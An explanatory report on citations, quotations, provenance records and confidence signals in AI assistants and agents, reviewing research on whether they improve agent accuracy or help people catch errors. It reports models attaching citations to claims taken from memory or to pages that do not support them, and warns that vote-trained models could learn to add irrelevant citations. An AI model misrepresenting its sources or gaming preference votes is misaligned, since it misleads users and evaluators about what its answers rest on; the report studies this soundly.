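# Citations, provenance displays and uncertainty signals in AI systems: who uses them, people or agents?

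## What are these components, and what would it mean for one to serve mainly people?

AI products add source citations, quoted passages, confidence levels and explanations to the answers of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model produces the text. Other software chooses which documents the model receives, runs the searches or calculations specified in the model's output, and displays the result. Engineers call this software scaffolding, or a harness.

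The usual reason for adding these components is to let a person check the answer. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) lists three purposes for attribution, the practice of backing generated statements with evidence. The first is to let users validate a model's claims. The other two do not need a user: keeping the generated text close to its sources, which should reduce invention, and giving evaluators a framework for scoring the evidence. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that 91% put citations in the final response, where a user can follow them. Few kept citations in intermediate text for the model's own use. The review's 91% figure does not show whether citations improve anyone's judgement, or what happens to them when no person reads the output.

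### One invoice, two systems

Suppose a company has a contract to buy valves at $40 each, and the supplier sends an invoice for $44 each. An AI system checks the invoice against the contract.

An AI system working as an assistant might answer an accountant's question about an invoice by saying that the price is wrong. It links the contract, quotes the pricing clause, puts its confidence at 85% and gives its reasons, and the accountant decides what to do. If the system works as an agent, it pays or rejects the invoice itself. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools (functions in other software, such as a document search or a bank transfer) in a loop, with little or no human input between steps.

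Both versions are plausible. Microsoft lists "invoice contract verification" among the uses of Azure Content Understanding, a service that turns documents into structured data, and also sells it for agents. Some products fall between the two. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, that agent monitors a mailbox for invoices, extracts the data and matches the vendor on its own, but creates draft purchase documents for a person to review.

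### The five components

The link to the contract is a **source citation**, a pointer from a claim in the output to a document that supposedly supports it. The citation has support if the contract backs the claim, so a working link to another supplier's contract has none. Pointers vary in precision. Anthropic's *Citations*, the developer documentation for a feature of the company's Claude models, describes pointers to a range of pages in a PDF or a range of characters in plain text. Coarser pointers are more common in research. Schreieder and colleagues found that 43% of studies cite whole documents and 40% cite paragraphs, while 12% cite single sentences. The accountant still has most of the checking to do if the citation only links to a sixty-page contract.

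**Quoted evidence** is the exact passage from the source, shown next to the claim. The accountant can compare "$40 per unit" with the invoice without opening anything. But the quotation omits the surrounding text, so it can be accurate and still mislead if, for example, the next clause allows a price rise from January.

A **provenance record** is stored data on where a piece of content came from and what was done to it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, publishes a common format for these records. Its *PROV-Overview* (2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to assess its quality or reliability. For the invoice, the record might list the email, the attached PDF, the program that read the text, the search that returned two versions of the contract, and the version the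 model used. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) treats a quotation as one kind of derivation, so the quoted clause could also be an entry in the record, though most of the other entries would be no use as evidence about the price.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what influenced an agent's result from what supports it. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. Suppose the model took the $40 from a contract that expired last year. A complete and correct provenance record will show this, but the claim will still lack support. Conversely, the system might use the expired contract but link to the current one, which happens to contain the same price. That citation supports the claim but is not faithful, because it does not reflect what the system relied on.

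The 85% is an **uncertainty signal**, meaning any estimate of how likely an output is to be wrong. It gives the accountant some idea of how carefully to check, but not where to look. It also matters what the number measures. Microsoft's service attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each value it extracts from a document. A score of 0.99 on "$44" means that the service very probably read the figure correctly, but has no bearing on whether $44 breaks the contract.

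The last component is the **explanation**, text that gives reasons for an output or describes how the system reached it, such as "The contract fixes the price until December, and no amendment allows a rise." The model composes this text, whereas a quotation comes from the source and a provenance record comes from logs. An explanation can therefore be sensible, even correct, without describing what happened inside the system. Developers sometimes have to accept this limitation. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide to getting machine-readable answers from Claude, warns that the model may refuse to fill a field that asks for its step-by-step reasoning, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

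### Signals and displays

If a program stores the number 0.85 and the screen says "85% sure", the number is the signal and the words are the display, the form in which a person sees it. A designer could also show the same signal as an amber light or the phrase "fairly sure".

Software can use an uncertainty signal without displaying it. Microsoft suggests in its best-practice guidance that an invoice go to manual review when the confidence score for the total falls below 0.80, with a lower threshold for an unimportant comments field and a higher one for a contract's termination date. The reviewer need not see the score that triggered the review. Developers can see the same scores, however. Microsoft's *From Sync APIs to support for the GPT-5 model series* (2026) describes a studio where they inspect each extracted value, a box marking its place in the document, and its confidence score before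 deploying the system.

Citations and provenance records also consist of data and a display. A stored location in a contract is data, and the footnote, link or highlighted sentence that shows it is the display. Schreieder and colleagues count six display styles, of which in-line references are the most common, appearing in 62% of studies. Evidence that a display fails to help people is not evidence against the underlying data, which may still be useful to software or in a better display.

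### The deletion test

The deletion test is one way to find out whom a component serves. It removes the component, keeps the model fixed, and measures the change in both the agent's success at the task and a person's accuracy at judging the output. Machine-learning researchers routinely do the agent's half, removing part of a system and running it again, which they call an ablation. This report introduces the pairing of the two measurements, which is not an established instrument.

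Write A for the agent's success rate and H for the share of outputs that a person judges correctly. The test then yields two differences:

ΔA = A(with the component) − A(without it)

ΔH = H(with the component) − H(without it)

A component serves mainly people only if ΔH is clearly positive and ΔA is close to zero. If both are positive, it serves people and agents alike, even if it looks designed for people. If only ΔA is positive, it is a working part of the agent that people can also see. If both are zero, it is decoration. ΔH can also be negative. For example, a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer may lead the accountant to approve something they would have queried if they had seen only the answer.

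H can be high even when the person checks nothing. If a system is right about 90 invoices out of 100, an accountant who accepts every answer unread will judge 90 outputs correctly. Suppose the system then adds quoted clauses, and the accountant catches 6 of the 10 errors but wrongly rejects 2 of the 90 right answers. H rises only from 90% to 94%, while the share of errors caught rises from 0% to 60%. It is therefore better to report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones. Researchers call doing both well "appropriate reliance".

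Provenance traces that seem meant for auditors can also help the agent, as an example from outside accounting shows. *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes Beaver, a harness for an agent that extracts data from medical papers into a table. The paper compares the agent's output with expert-prepared records covering 20 attributes in 23 papers. With the model unchanged, removing the provenance traces, which link each extracted value to its place in the paper, cut the score from 81.0 to 70.7 out of 100, even though the scoring gave no credit for the traces themselves. Repeated runs varied by about two points or less, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

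It is less certain why the traces helped that much. An automated process had revised Beaver over 34 rounds of testing and diagnosis, and Zhang and Liu suggest that the traces helped mainly there, by making failures easier to find and fix. Their ablation withheld the traces throughout those rounds, so it cannot show how much worse a finished agent would perform if the traces were removed only after development. Eight of the 23 papers had also been used in development. Nobody measured whether the traces helped people judge the tables, so ΔH is unknown.

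Beaver also shows that the timing of a deletion matters, because removing a part while engineers are building an agent tests something different from removing it afterwards. It matters just as much whether the experimenter deletes a signal or only its display. If the experimenter hides the "85% sure" from the accountant, an agent that reads the number directly will perform exactly as before. Almost any display will pass the agent's half of the test in this trivial way, so the informative test is to delete the signal itself.

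### What an agent can do with a component

An agent can discard a component, ignore it or repurpose it.

A system **discards** a component when it never produces it or doesn't keep it. Payment software usually needs a strict machine-readable record, with fields such as supplier, amount and decision. Anthropic's guide to structured outputs states that combining its citations feature with a strict format returns an error, because citations have to sit between pieces of ordinary text. An invoice agent that uses the strict format therefore outputs its decision without citations from the feature. Developers can work around this, and Anthropic's citations page shows how to request one cited line per field and convert the lines into a record afterwards. Discarding is therefore often an implementation choice, and is poor evidence that an agent could not have used the component.

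To **ignore** a component is to read it without acting any differently. For example, one agent might extract a price from a blurred scan and pass it on with a confidence of 0.55, and a second agent might pay that price as though it were certain. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty in language models, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe how errors spread through groups of agents when one agent treats doubtful information from another as fact.

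To **repurpose** a component is to use it to act better. The second agent could respond to the 0.55 by requesting a cleaner scan, searching for the purchase order or declining to pay. Zhang and colleagues survey methods of this kind, which use uncertainty as a control signal that leads the agent to ask a question, abstain or call a tool, rather than as a score on a finished answer.

In the agent's half of the deletion test, ΔA is about zero whether the agent discards the component or ignores it. The difference matters to anyone who investigates a bad payment later, because an ignored quotation may still be in the log but a discarded one is gone. If the agent successfully repurposes the component, ΔA is positive. A ΔA of zero applies only to the agent tested, as it was built. The same test may give a different result on next year's agent if developers find a way to use the component.

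### Differential development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, but that people can still affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. In the invoice case, this means choosing what to build so that tools that help the accountant decide improve faster than agents that decide in the accountant's place.

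Treating assistance as protective is a later application of Bostrom's idea. His list of technologies worth promoting does not settle whether this is right, because it includes both intelligence augmentation and superintelligence.

The choice is harder because assistants and agents are not separate technologies. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes both direct access to Claude and a ready-made harness that runs Claude as an autonomous agent, and Anthropic also offers the models it lists for the harness for direct use. A model that reads contracts more accurately improves both the invoice assistant and the invoice agent. Only changes to the scaffolding can favour the assistant, and the argument that spending on citations or confidence displays does so depends on agents gaining less from them.

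## Where are citations made in an AI system, and does it work as well without them?

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and what it has already written can influence what comes next. So within a single answer, a citation can help the model only if it comes before the text it is meant to improve. In many systems, the citation comes after that text and is produced largely by ordinary software.

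### How Claude produces a citation

Suppose the accountant asks Claude whether the contract fixes the price of the valves. Anthropic's documentation for its citations feature describes roughly this sequence:

1. The accountant's program sends the question and the contract, with citations switched on.
2. Anthropic's software extracts the text of the contract and splits it into sentences, the smallest units that Claude can cite. A developer who prefers other units, such as whole clauses, can supply them instead.
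3. Claude reads the sentences and writes an answer that includes pointers to some of them, in a standard format.
4. Software converts each pointer into a position in the contract and copies the text at that position into a separate field.
5. The accountant's program displays that field, or doesn't.

Claude chooses the clause but does not have to type it out. This should prevent misquotation, although Claude can still choose the wrong clause.

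Anthropic charges by the token, and its prices reflect the same division of labour. The quoted text does not count as output, or as input if the program sends it back with the accountant's next question. (Switching citations on does add slightly to the input, because of extra instructions and the splitting into sentences.) Software therefore assembles the quotation for the reader, and a program could discard it without changing the answer. Anthropic (2025) promotes the feature to developers on these grounds, under the heading "Trust by verification".

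This does not show that Claude can do without the evidence. When it wrote about the price, the whole contract was in its context, the text it can read while answering. The contract will be there for the next question too if the program sends the conversation again. Deleting the quotation does not remove the clause from the contract. The prices are also weak evidence about what Claude reads later, since it may still be able to read text that is free of charge. Claude also writes the pointers, so they could in principle affect the sentences after them.

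Conversely, Claude can read but not cite the title and context note that developers may attach to each document. If a developer writes in the note that an amendment has replaced the contract, Claude's answer may depend on the note while every citation points to the old clauses.

Anthropic does not support its citation feature in its Managed Agents harness, but developers who build their own agents can use it. One customer Anthropic quotes is Endex, which sells an autonomous agent to financial firms. Its chief executive says the feature cut invented sources and formatting faults from 10% to 0% and improved accuracy in multi-stage research, but gives no figure for the accuracy gain. Endex's earlier prompts already asked for references, so its experience is not a comparison of citing with not citing.

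### Links for people, lists for the record

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, describes a similar design in which the model outputs a short source identifier between special markers and the developer's system turns it into a link or a highlighted line. The guide includes code for removing the markers altogether. It also warns that unfamiliar marker formats cause more citation errors, especially on hard tasks, where the model spends most of its reasoning on the task. If that is right, citing and the task compete for the same limited reasoning, though the guide does not measure the effect.

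For web searches, OpenAI goes further and requires any interface that shows web results, or information from them, to include inline citations as "prominent, clickable links". This requirement concerns interfaces, and an agent that passes its search results straight to another program has no screen on which to show a link.

OpenAI's search tool can also return a list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, returns such a list by default. It includes pages that the agent opened and judged irrelevant, which xAI says it keeps for transparency. Software compiles this provenance record from the agent's tool calls, so the model cannot leave a page out. Grok adds the source citations to its answer as inline links, and their presence and placement depend on the model. Developers can turn these links off, and in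 xAI's own Python toolkit they are off by default.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to files, databases and other sources of context, lets developers state whom a piece of content is for. Its optional "audience" field can be set to "user", "assistant" (the model), or both, and an application can filter on it. For example, a contract database could label a link to the signed PDF "user", for an accountant, and the extracted price table "assistant". The field is only a hint, and applications may ignore it. It is a sign that engineers have wanted to separate the two audiences, but it records only what a developer intended. A model might still have made good use of content labelled for people.

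### Citations after the research has ended

The separation is clearest in Claude's Research feature, which Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described in June 2025. A lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and report what they find. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to search again. When it has enough information, the system leaves this loop and passes everything to a separate "CitationAgent", which goes through the documents and the report to work out where citations belong. The user then receives the report with its citations.

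The CitationAgent starts after the research is finished, so it cannot improve the findings. Without it, the user would presumably get the same findings without references. This conclusion is inferred from the order of the steps, not from an experiment, and it applies only to the citations themselves. The system has to keep the documents until the end so that the CitationAgent can search them, and the lead agent may well consider where a finding came from when deciding what to look for next.

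### Accuracy with and without citations

In most systems that answer questions from documents, the model cites as it writes rather than in a separate step, so citing could make its answers better or worse. Several groups have compared answers written with and without citations.

An early comparison used models from LongCite, a 2024 project that trained small models to cite individual sentences of long documents. Its developers also trained a control model, LongSFT, on the same questions and answers without the citations. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) later ran their own copy of the citing model. A stronger model graded the answers on five datasets after the researchers removed the citations. The citing model averaged 69.6 and the control 67.6. Chuang and colleagues call these scores similar, which is reasonable because more than half of the gain came from one dataset,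 summaries of government reports, and the two scores come from different teams' runs.

Their own contribution was to train the citing model to choose better citations. The score for citation quality rose from 73.8 to 77.9, but the score for the answers only moved from 69.6 to 69.8. The order of writing helps to explain why. Write C for the documents, Q for the question, r₁, r₂ and so on for the statements in the answer, and e₁, e₂ and so on for their citations. The model then draws each statement and citation from these probability distributions:

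rᵢ ~ p( · | C, Q, r₁, e₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, eᵢ₋₁)

eᵢ ~ p( · | C, Q, r₁, e₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

The model writes a statement first and then generates a citation based on it, so the citation cannot improve that statement. The citation can influence later statements, and training on citations can change the model in general.

The same paper reports a much larger gap, but it deserves less weight. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model not specially trained to cite, scored 60.2 without citations and 71.7 with them. The score without citations again comes from the LongCite team, and about half of the difference comes from one dataset, where the score rises from 39.4 to 67.8. That looks more like a difference in set-up than an effect of citing.

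In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on synthetic questions and answers, once with citations and once without, and the version with citations answered less accurately. They suggest that a marker such as "[3]" means almost nothing to the model, and that it interrupts the patterns the model learned from ordinary text and draws its attention away from the content.

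To fix this, Yu and colleagues gave the marker a meaning. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and they replaced the numbers for "[3]" with the average of those for the words in document 3. They also trained the model to attend more to earlier markers as it writes. Compared with ordinary training on the same kind of data, average correctness across three datasets rose from 22.1 to 24.3, although it fell on one of them. When they restored the plain markers and kept the rest of the method, correctness dropped on all three, for example from 48.8 to 40.9 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. The model does seem to repurpose the citation here, but only after the marker was redesigned, and readers still see "[3]" rather than the new content.

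*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. The researchers tested three ways of making two small open models follow every claim with a document number and an exact quotation. The "prompted" version only gave the models instructions. In the "repaired" version, software replaced any inexact quotation with the closest passage in the cited document. In the "constrained" version, software blocked any token that would break the format or depart from the source's wording. The table gives most of the scores. They measure correct classification for yes/no questions and overlap with the wording of a reference answer for the others, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

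| Questions | No citations | Prompted | Repaired | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, yes/no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| Biomedical, factual | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| Biomedical, list | 30.7 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| Biomedical, summary | 27.0 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
| General (ASQA), factual | 12.5 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| Expert, yes/no | 49.0 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| Expert, list | 17.3 | 17.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
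| Expert, summary | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 16.6 |

On the biomedical questions, the repaired version scores about 20 points higher on average than the version without citations. But the largest gain, from 38.6 to 81.8, appears where citations were often missing. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that the prompted models tended to answer yes or no immediately and cite a sentence or two later, if at all. They discount the score for this reason, because they wanted answers with evidence attached. This pattern also weakens the case that citing improves accuracy, because a citation written after the answer cannot have helped the model choose it. The request for citations, or some other difference between the set-ups, must have produced this gain, and may account for some of the others.

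The gains also mostly disappear on the expert questions, where the constrained version does worse on yes/no questions than the version without citations. Scores on the general questions were low because the system returned a refusal whenever the model failed to produce a valid quotation after several attempts, which happened about 40% of the time.

These comparisons show no consistent benefit or harm. Something other than citing could plausibly explain the better results, except those from the redesigned markers. All the models are small by the standards of late 2026, and none was acting as an agent, so the effect on a strong agent's work could be better or worse. Training that specifically rewards an agent for citing is a separate matter.

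### Quoting first and answering second

A developer can also have the model copy out the relevant passages before it answers, instead of citing them afterwards, so that the quotations are in its context when it writes the answer. In a sixty-page contract, this could help the model find the pricing clause and stay focused on it. The quotations would then help the model produce its answer, so removing them might hurt the agent's performance even if no person ever reads them.

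In the available tests, methods that select material from the documents before answering gave less correct answers on average. Yu and colleagues ran one such method, "Attribute First, then Generate", for comparison. It selects content from the documents, plans the sentences and then writes them one by one. Its average correctness was 10.9, against 22.1 when the same model received the documents and instructions to cite. It did slightly better on questions that call for a long explanation (10.8 against 9.2) and far worse on questions with many correct answers (3.6 against 18.6). Another method condensed the documents into key snippets before the model answered. The citation score rose from 35.3 to 48.5, but correctness fell to 11.6. A likely reason is that the model cannot use what the selection step leaves out, which matters most when the question asks for a long list.

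*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) tested a larger model and found little difference in accuracy. An agent that had to submit its evidence and have it validated before it could answer got 20 of 25 questions right, and the ordinary version got 19.

None of these experiments changes only the position of the quotation. The methods Yu and colleagues tested add planning or shorten the source text, and the agent in the other study faced an extra check. A better test would keep the full document in the context and vary only whether the model quotes before or after it answers.

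### Do citations reflect what the system relied on?

Readers can check whether a cited page supports the claim attached to it, but faithfulness also depends on what produced the answer, as the example of the expired contract showed. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied another way a citation can be unfaithful. The model already has the answer from its training, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and then looks for a document that agrees. They call this post-rationalisation, and it affected up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

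Wallat and colleagues class citations as unfaithful by design if the system attaches them after it has written the answer. Anthropic's CitationAgent would fall into this class. The label is slightly harsh in its case, because the CitationAgent works from documents that the research agents gathered, and it may often pick the one the report relied on. But it has to infer which one that was by comparing the documents with the report.

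Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models answer from the retrieved passages or from what they learned in training. They took answers containing a value, such as a year, that also appeared in the passages, changed that value everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gives the altered value must have used the passages, and one that repeats the original must have relied on its training.

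Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Within one family of models, the rate rose with size, from 1.2% in the smallest to 13.3% in the largest. The rate also depends on the size of the alteration. For the largest model in that family, it was 8.5% when a year was shifted by two to five years and 17.6% when it was shifted by 120 to 200, presumably because an absurd date is easier to reject. Wallat and colleagues used a different model and test, so their 57% is not directly comparable.

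The four larger models in the study attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages, so a reader cannot tell the two apart by whether a citation is present. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at separating them. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. Their argument is convincing for ordinary documents but fits their own test less well, since the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory and the checkers still missed the contradiction. The checkers also seem to have been poor at noticing a changed date in that test.

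Another way to investigate faithfulness is to remove the cited text and see what happens. Chuang and colleagues turn this into two measurements. With E for the cited sentences and r for the statement:

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Necessity is high if the statement becomes much less probable when the cited sentences are removed. Sufficiency is high if the statement stays probable when only those sentences remain. Both measures can mislead when the model has memorized the fact or a second document repeats it, because the statement then stays probable whatever the experimenter deletes. Abbas and colleagues found that removing one passage at a time only weakly indicated whether a claim came from the model's memory.

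Terrenzi and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent, but measured whether its answers were right instead of measuring probabilities. Their agent answers questions by exploring a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by labelled relationships, with passages of text attached. They set aside five of their 30 questions because the model could answer them from memory. On a typical question, the agent visited about twelve entities and cited two. They then removed different entities from the graph and ran the agent again from the start.

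| What the researchers removed | Right answers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 |
| The cited entities | 9 |
| The same number of random uncited items | 21 |
| Entities the agent had visited but not cited | 17 |
| Everything except the cited entities | 17 |

The random removals are an important control because any deletion might confuse an agent. Here a random one did no harm, while removing the cited entities led to ten fewer right answers, so the citations evidently pointed to material that the agent needed. They may also have been incomplete. Removing the uncited entities led to two fewer right answers, which could easily be chance in a test this small, although accuracy also fell in the three other systems given the same removal. The agent that had to submit its evidence first depended heavily on uncited material. With only its cited entities left, it went from 20 right answers to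 7. Terrenzi and colleagues think that the neighbouring entities and the links between them guide the search, even if they are never cited.

Because this experiment removes the evidence rather than the citation, it shows that the agent needed the entities it cited, but not whether it needed to cite them. A separate program that looked for matching entities afterwards might have chosen the same two. Someone investigating a wrong answer would also want to see the other ten. A complete log, like xAI's list of pages, would include them but would not show which two the answer depended on.

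## Do citations help people catch errors?

A citation can help someone catch an error only if they look at the source and find a reason there to change their mind. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately. Some have measured how well cited pages support the claims they are cited for. Others have measured how often people look at the pages, how citations affect trust, or how many wrong answers people reject.

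### What a checker would find

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. Software matched the sentences with their citations and fetched the cited pages. The researchers then checked whether each link opens, whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supports the sentence's particular facts, numbers and dates. They used a language model for the last two checks and reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments to calibrate the check of support.

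For each of the 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. The pages supported the claims they were cited for much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who opens a page only to check that it exists and is relevant would therefore miss most of the problems.

Citations also supported the models' claims less often when the researchers let the models search for longer. With a limit of 2 tool calls, 79% of GPT-5.4's citations and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's supported the claims they were attached to. With a limit of 150, 17% and 58% did. Onweller and colleagues suspect that a model that draws on many pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which. But their method may exaggerate the problem, because the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to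 every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been meant to cover.

A claim can also be true when its citation doesn't support it. A citation fails the test whether the page contradicts the claim, omits it or leaves the matter uncertain. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with web search a question about vitamin A in fish oil, and all ten reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations misrepresented the source. If the shared conclusion was right, a reader who rejected it because of the bad citations would have made a mistake.

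The fish-oil question comes from CITETRACE, a dataset that Seo and colleagues built from 11,200 questions on 28 Stack Exchange sites, covering subjects such as medicine, law and programming. Of the 761,495 citations they could evaluate, 30.6% distorted the source, usually because the source did not contain the claim. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model. In another test, 27.1% of citations pointed to an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. That figure comes from a table of source types and subjects, so it does not show that any particular blog was wrong.

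Few models did well at both choosing suitable sources and representing them accurately. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but distorted 42.3% of those it cited, while Claude Haiku distorted 12.3% but chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time. Since a response usually contains several citations, between 71% and 96% of responses had at least one flawed citation, depending on the model.

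The two studies' findings differ on whether citations are worse when there are more of them. Onweller and colleagues found lower support among the companies whose models cited most. Seo and colleagues found that distortion fell from 33.7% in responses with up to five citations to 28.2% in those with more than twenty. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. However, newer models do not always improve on older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% for support, compared with 77% for its predecessor.

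These support rates limit what checking can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 cited claims are true, and that the cited pages support 70% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. The support rate is then 64%, within the range that Onweller and colleagues found. A reader who opens every page and rejects every unsupported claim will catch 9 of the 10 errors but also reject 27 true claims. They will judge 72 claims correctly, compared with 90 for a reader who accepts everything unread. A lack of support on the cited page is therefore a better reason to look further than to reject the claim outright.

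### How often people look

In Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 undergraduates asked nine chat systems questions and judged the accuracy of the answers. They received no instructions about references. Interaction rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. The sample is tiny, but the task should have encouraged checking, so ordinary use may well involve less checking.

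Larger experiments also found that people usually do not check citations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people answers to difficult factual questions. When the answers included links, participants clicked on them in 22% to 28% of cases. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, counted a citation as checked if a participant hovered over it, which revealed the web address. Even by this lenient measure, participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (just under 10%), though about 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one.

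Participants in experiments have little at stake, and people may be more careful with questions that matter to them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared or donated up to October 2025. A language model classified the replies. In 28.7% of the 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, users either checked the answer, by asking for evidence or confirmation (such as "What is your source?"), or challenged it, by saying it was wrong or proposing another. The rest count as accepting, which only means that the user carried on without visible doubt.

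The 28.7% is not comparable with a click rate because the data do not include clicks. Someone who opened a source, found that it supported the answer and moved on counts as accepting. The figure also leaves out people who never replied. Checking here means asking the chatbot, so the user still depends on the system that made the claim.

Users may often have had no link to click. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a written-out web address, while 31.9% seemed to appeal to research, experts or some other authority. The second figure is too high, because about a third of the appeals that Biswas and Lin found by matching word patterns were not real ones. The first may be too low, because the saved conversations do not always preserve links that users saw. The gap is still large enough to suggest that many answers sounded well sourced without giving the reader a source.

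Doubt was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, the rate of checking and challenging was at least 71%. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing. A low average may therefore include some people who check often when they have a reason to, such as code that does not run.

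### Trust from citations that nobody reads

If most people do not open the sources, citations may affect them mainly by being present. To test this, Ding and colleagues had 303 people each type in ten questions of their own and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some saw relevant citations, found by searching Google for the answer after ChatGPT had written it, while others saw random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

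Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one.

Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less. This correlation has at least two plausible explanations. People may check because they already doubt the answer, or they may start to doubt it when they see an address unrelated to their question. Answers whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55 for trust, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant. This is consistent with the idea that the extra trust from citations disappears once someone checks them, but there were few checked answers to compare.

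Nobody recorded whether the answers were right, so the experiment cannot show whether relevant citations led people to trust wrong answers. But the random citations contained no information about the answers, so any trust they added was unjustified.

A much larger dataset suggests something similar about preferences. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a site where people put a question to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the response they preferred. With over 12,000 votes, the researchers could estimate how features of a response relate to its chance of winning:

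log [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = s_A − s_B + Σ βₖdₖ

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, dₖ is the difference between the responses in feature k (on a normalised scale), and βₖ is the weight of that feature. A language model sorted the citations in about 800 conversations by whether they supported their claims, were irrelevant to them or contradicted them. A one-unit lead in supporting citations multiplies the odds of winning by 1.33 (weight 0.285), and the same lead in irrelevant citations multiplies them by 1.31 (weight 0.273). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

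Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, but warn that their analysis is correlational. Responses with many citations may also be better in other ways, and a vote for a response does not mean the voter believed all of it. The result is still worrying for developers who use such votes to improve their models, because a model trained to win votes could learn to add citations without learning to choose relevant ones.

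### Experiments that count errors

Trust is a poor measure of accuracy, because more trust is good only when the answer is right. Three experiments had people judge a mix of right and wrong answers, so accuracy can be measured separately from trust. In the table, each arrow points from the plainer version to the version with more help.

| Experiment | Change in the display | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Time per answer |
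|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No sources → three links | 22% → 32% | 67% → 73% | 58 → 79 seconds |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article → three passages | 74% → 81% | 91% → 84% | 46 → 33 seconds |
| *HoT* | Plain text → highlights | 72% → 55% | 79% → 84% | 62 → 47 seconds |

The tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half of the answers were wrong. For answers without an explanation, which are the ones in the table, links helped people reject the wrong answers and accept the right ones, raising the share of correct judgements from about 45% to 53%. The extra trust that Ding and colleagues found could explain why people accepted more right answers, but not why they rejected more wrong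 ones.

This is the clearest evidence that ordinary source citations help people catch errors, though the effect was modest. Participants still accepted 68% of the wrong answers, and links made them more confident in their final answers even when the AI was wrong (5.43 out of 7, against 4.92 without links). The links were also unusually good, since the researchers took them from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate. A person who clicked could often see that the source contradicted the AI's answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had changed their own answer for this reason. Citations as unreliable as those in CITETRACE might help less.

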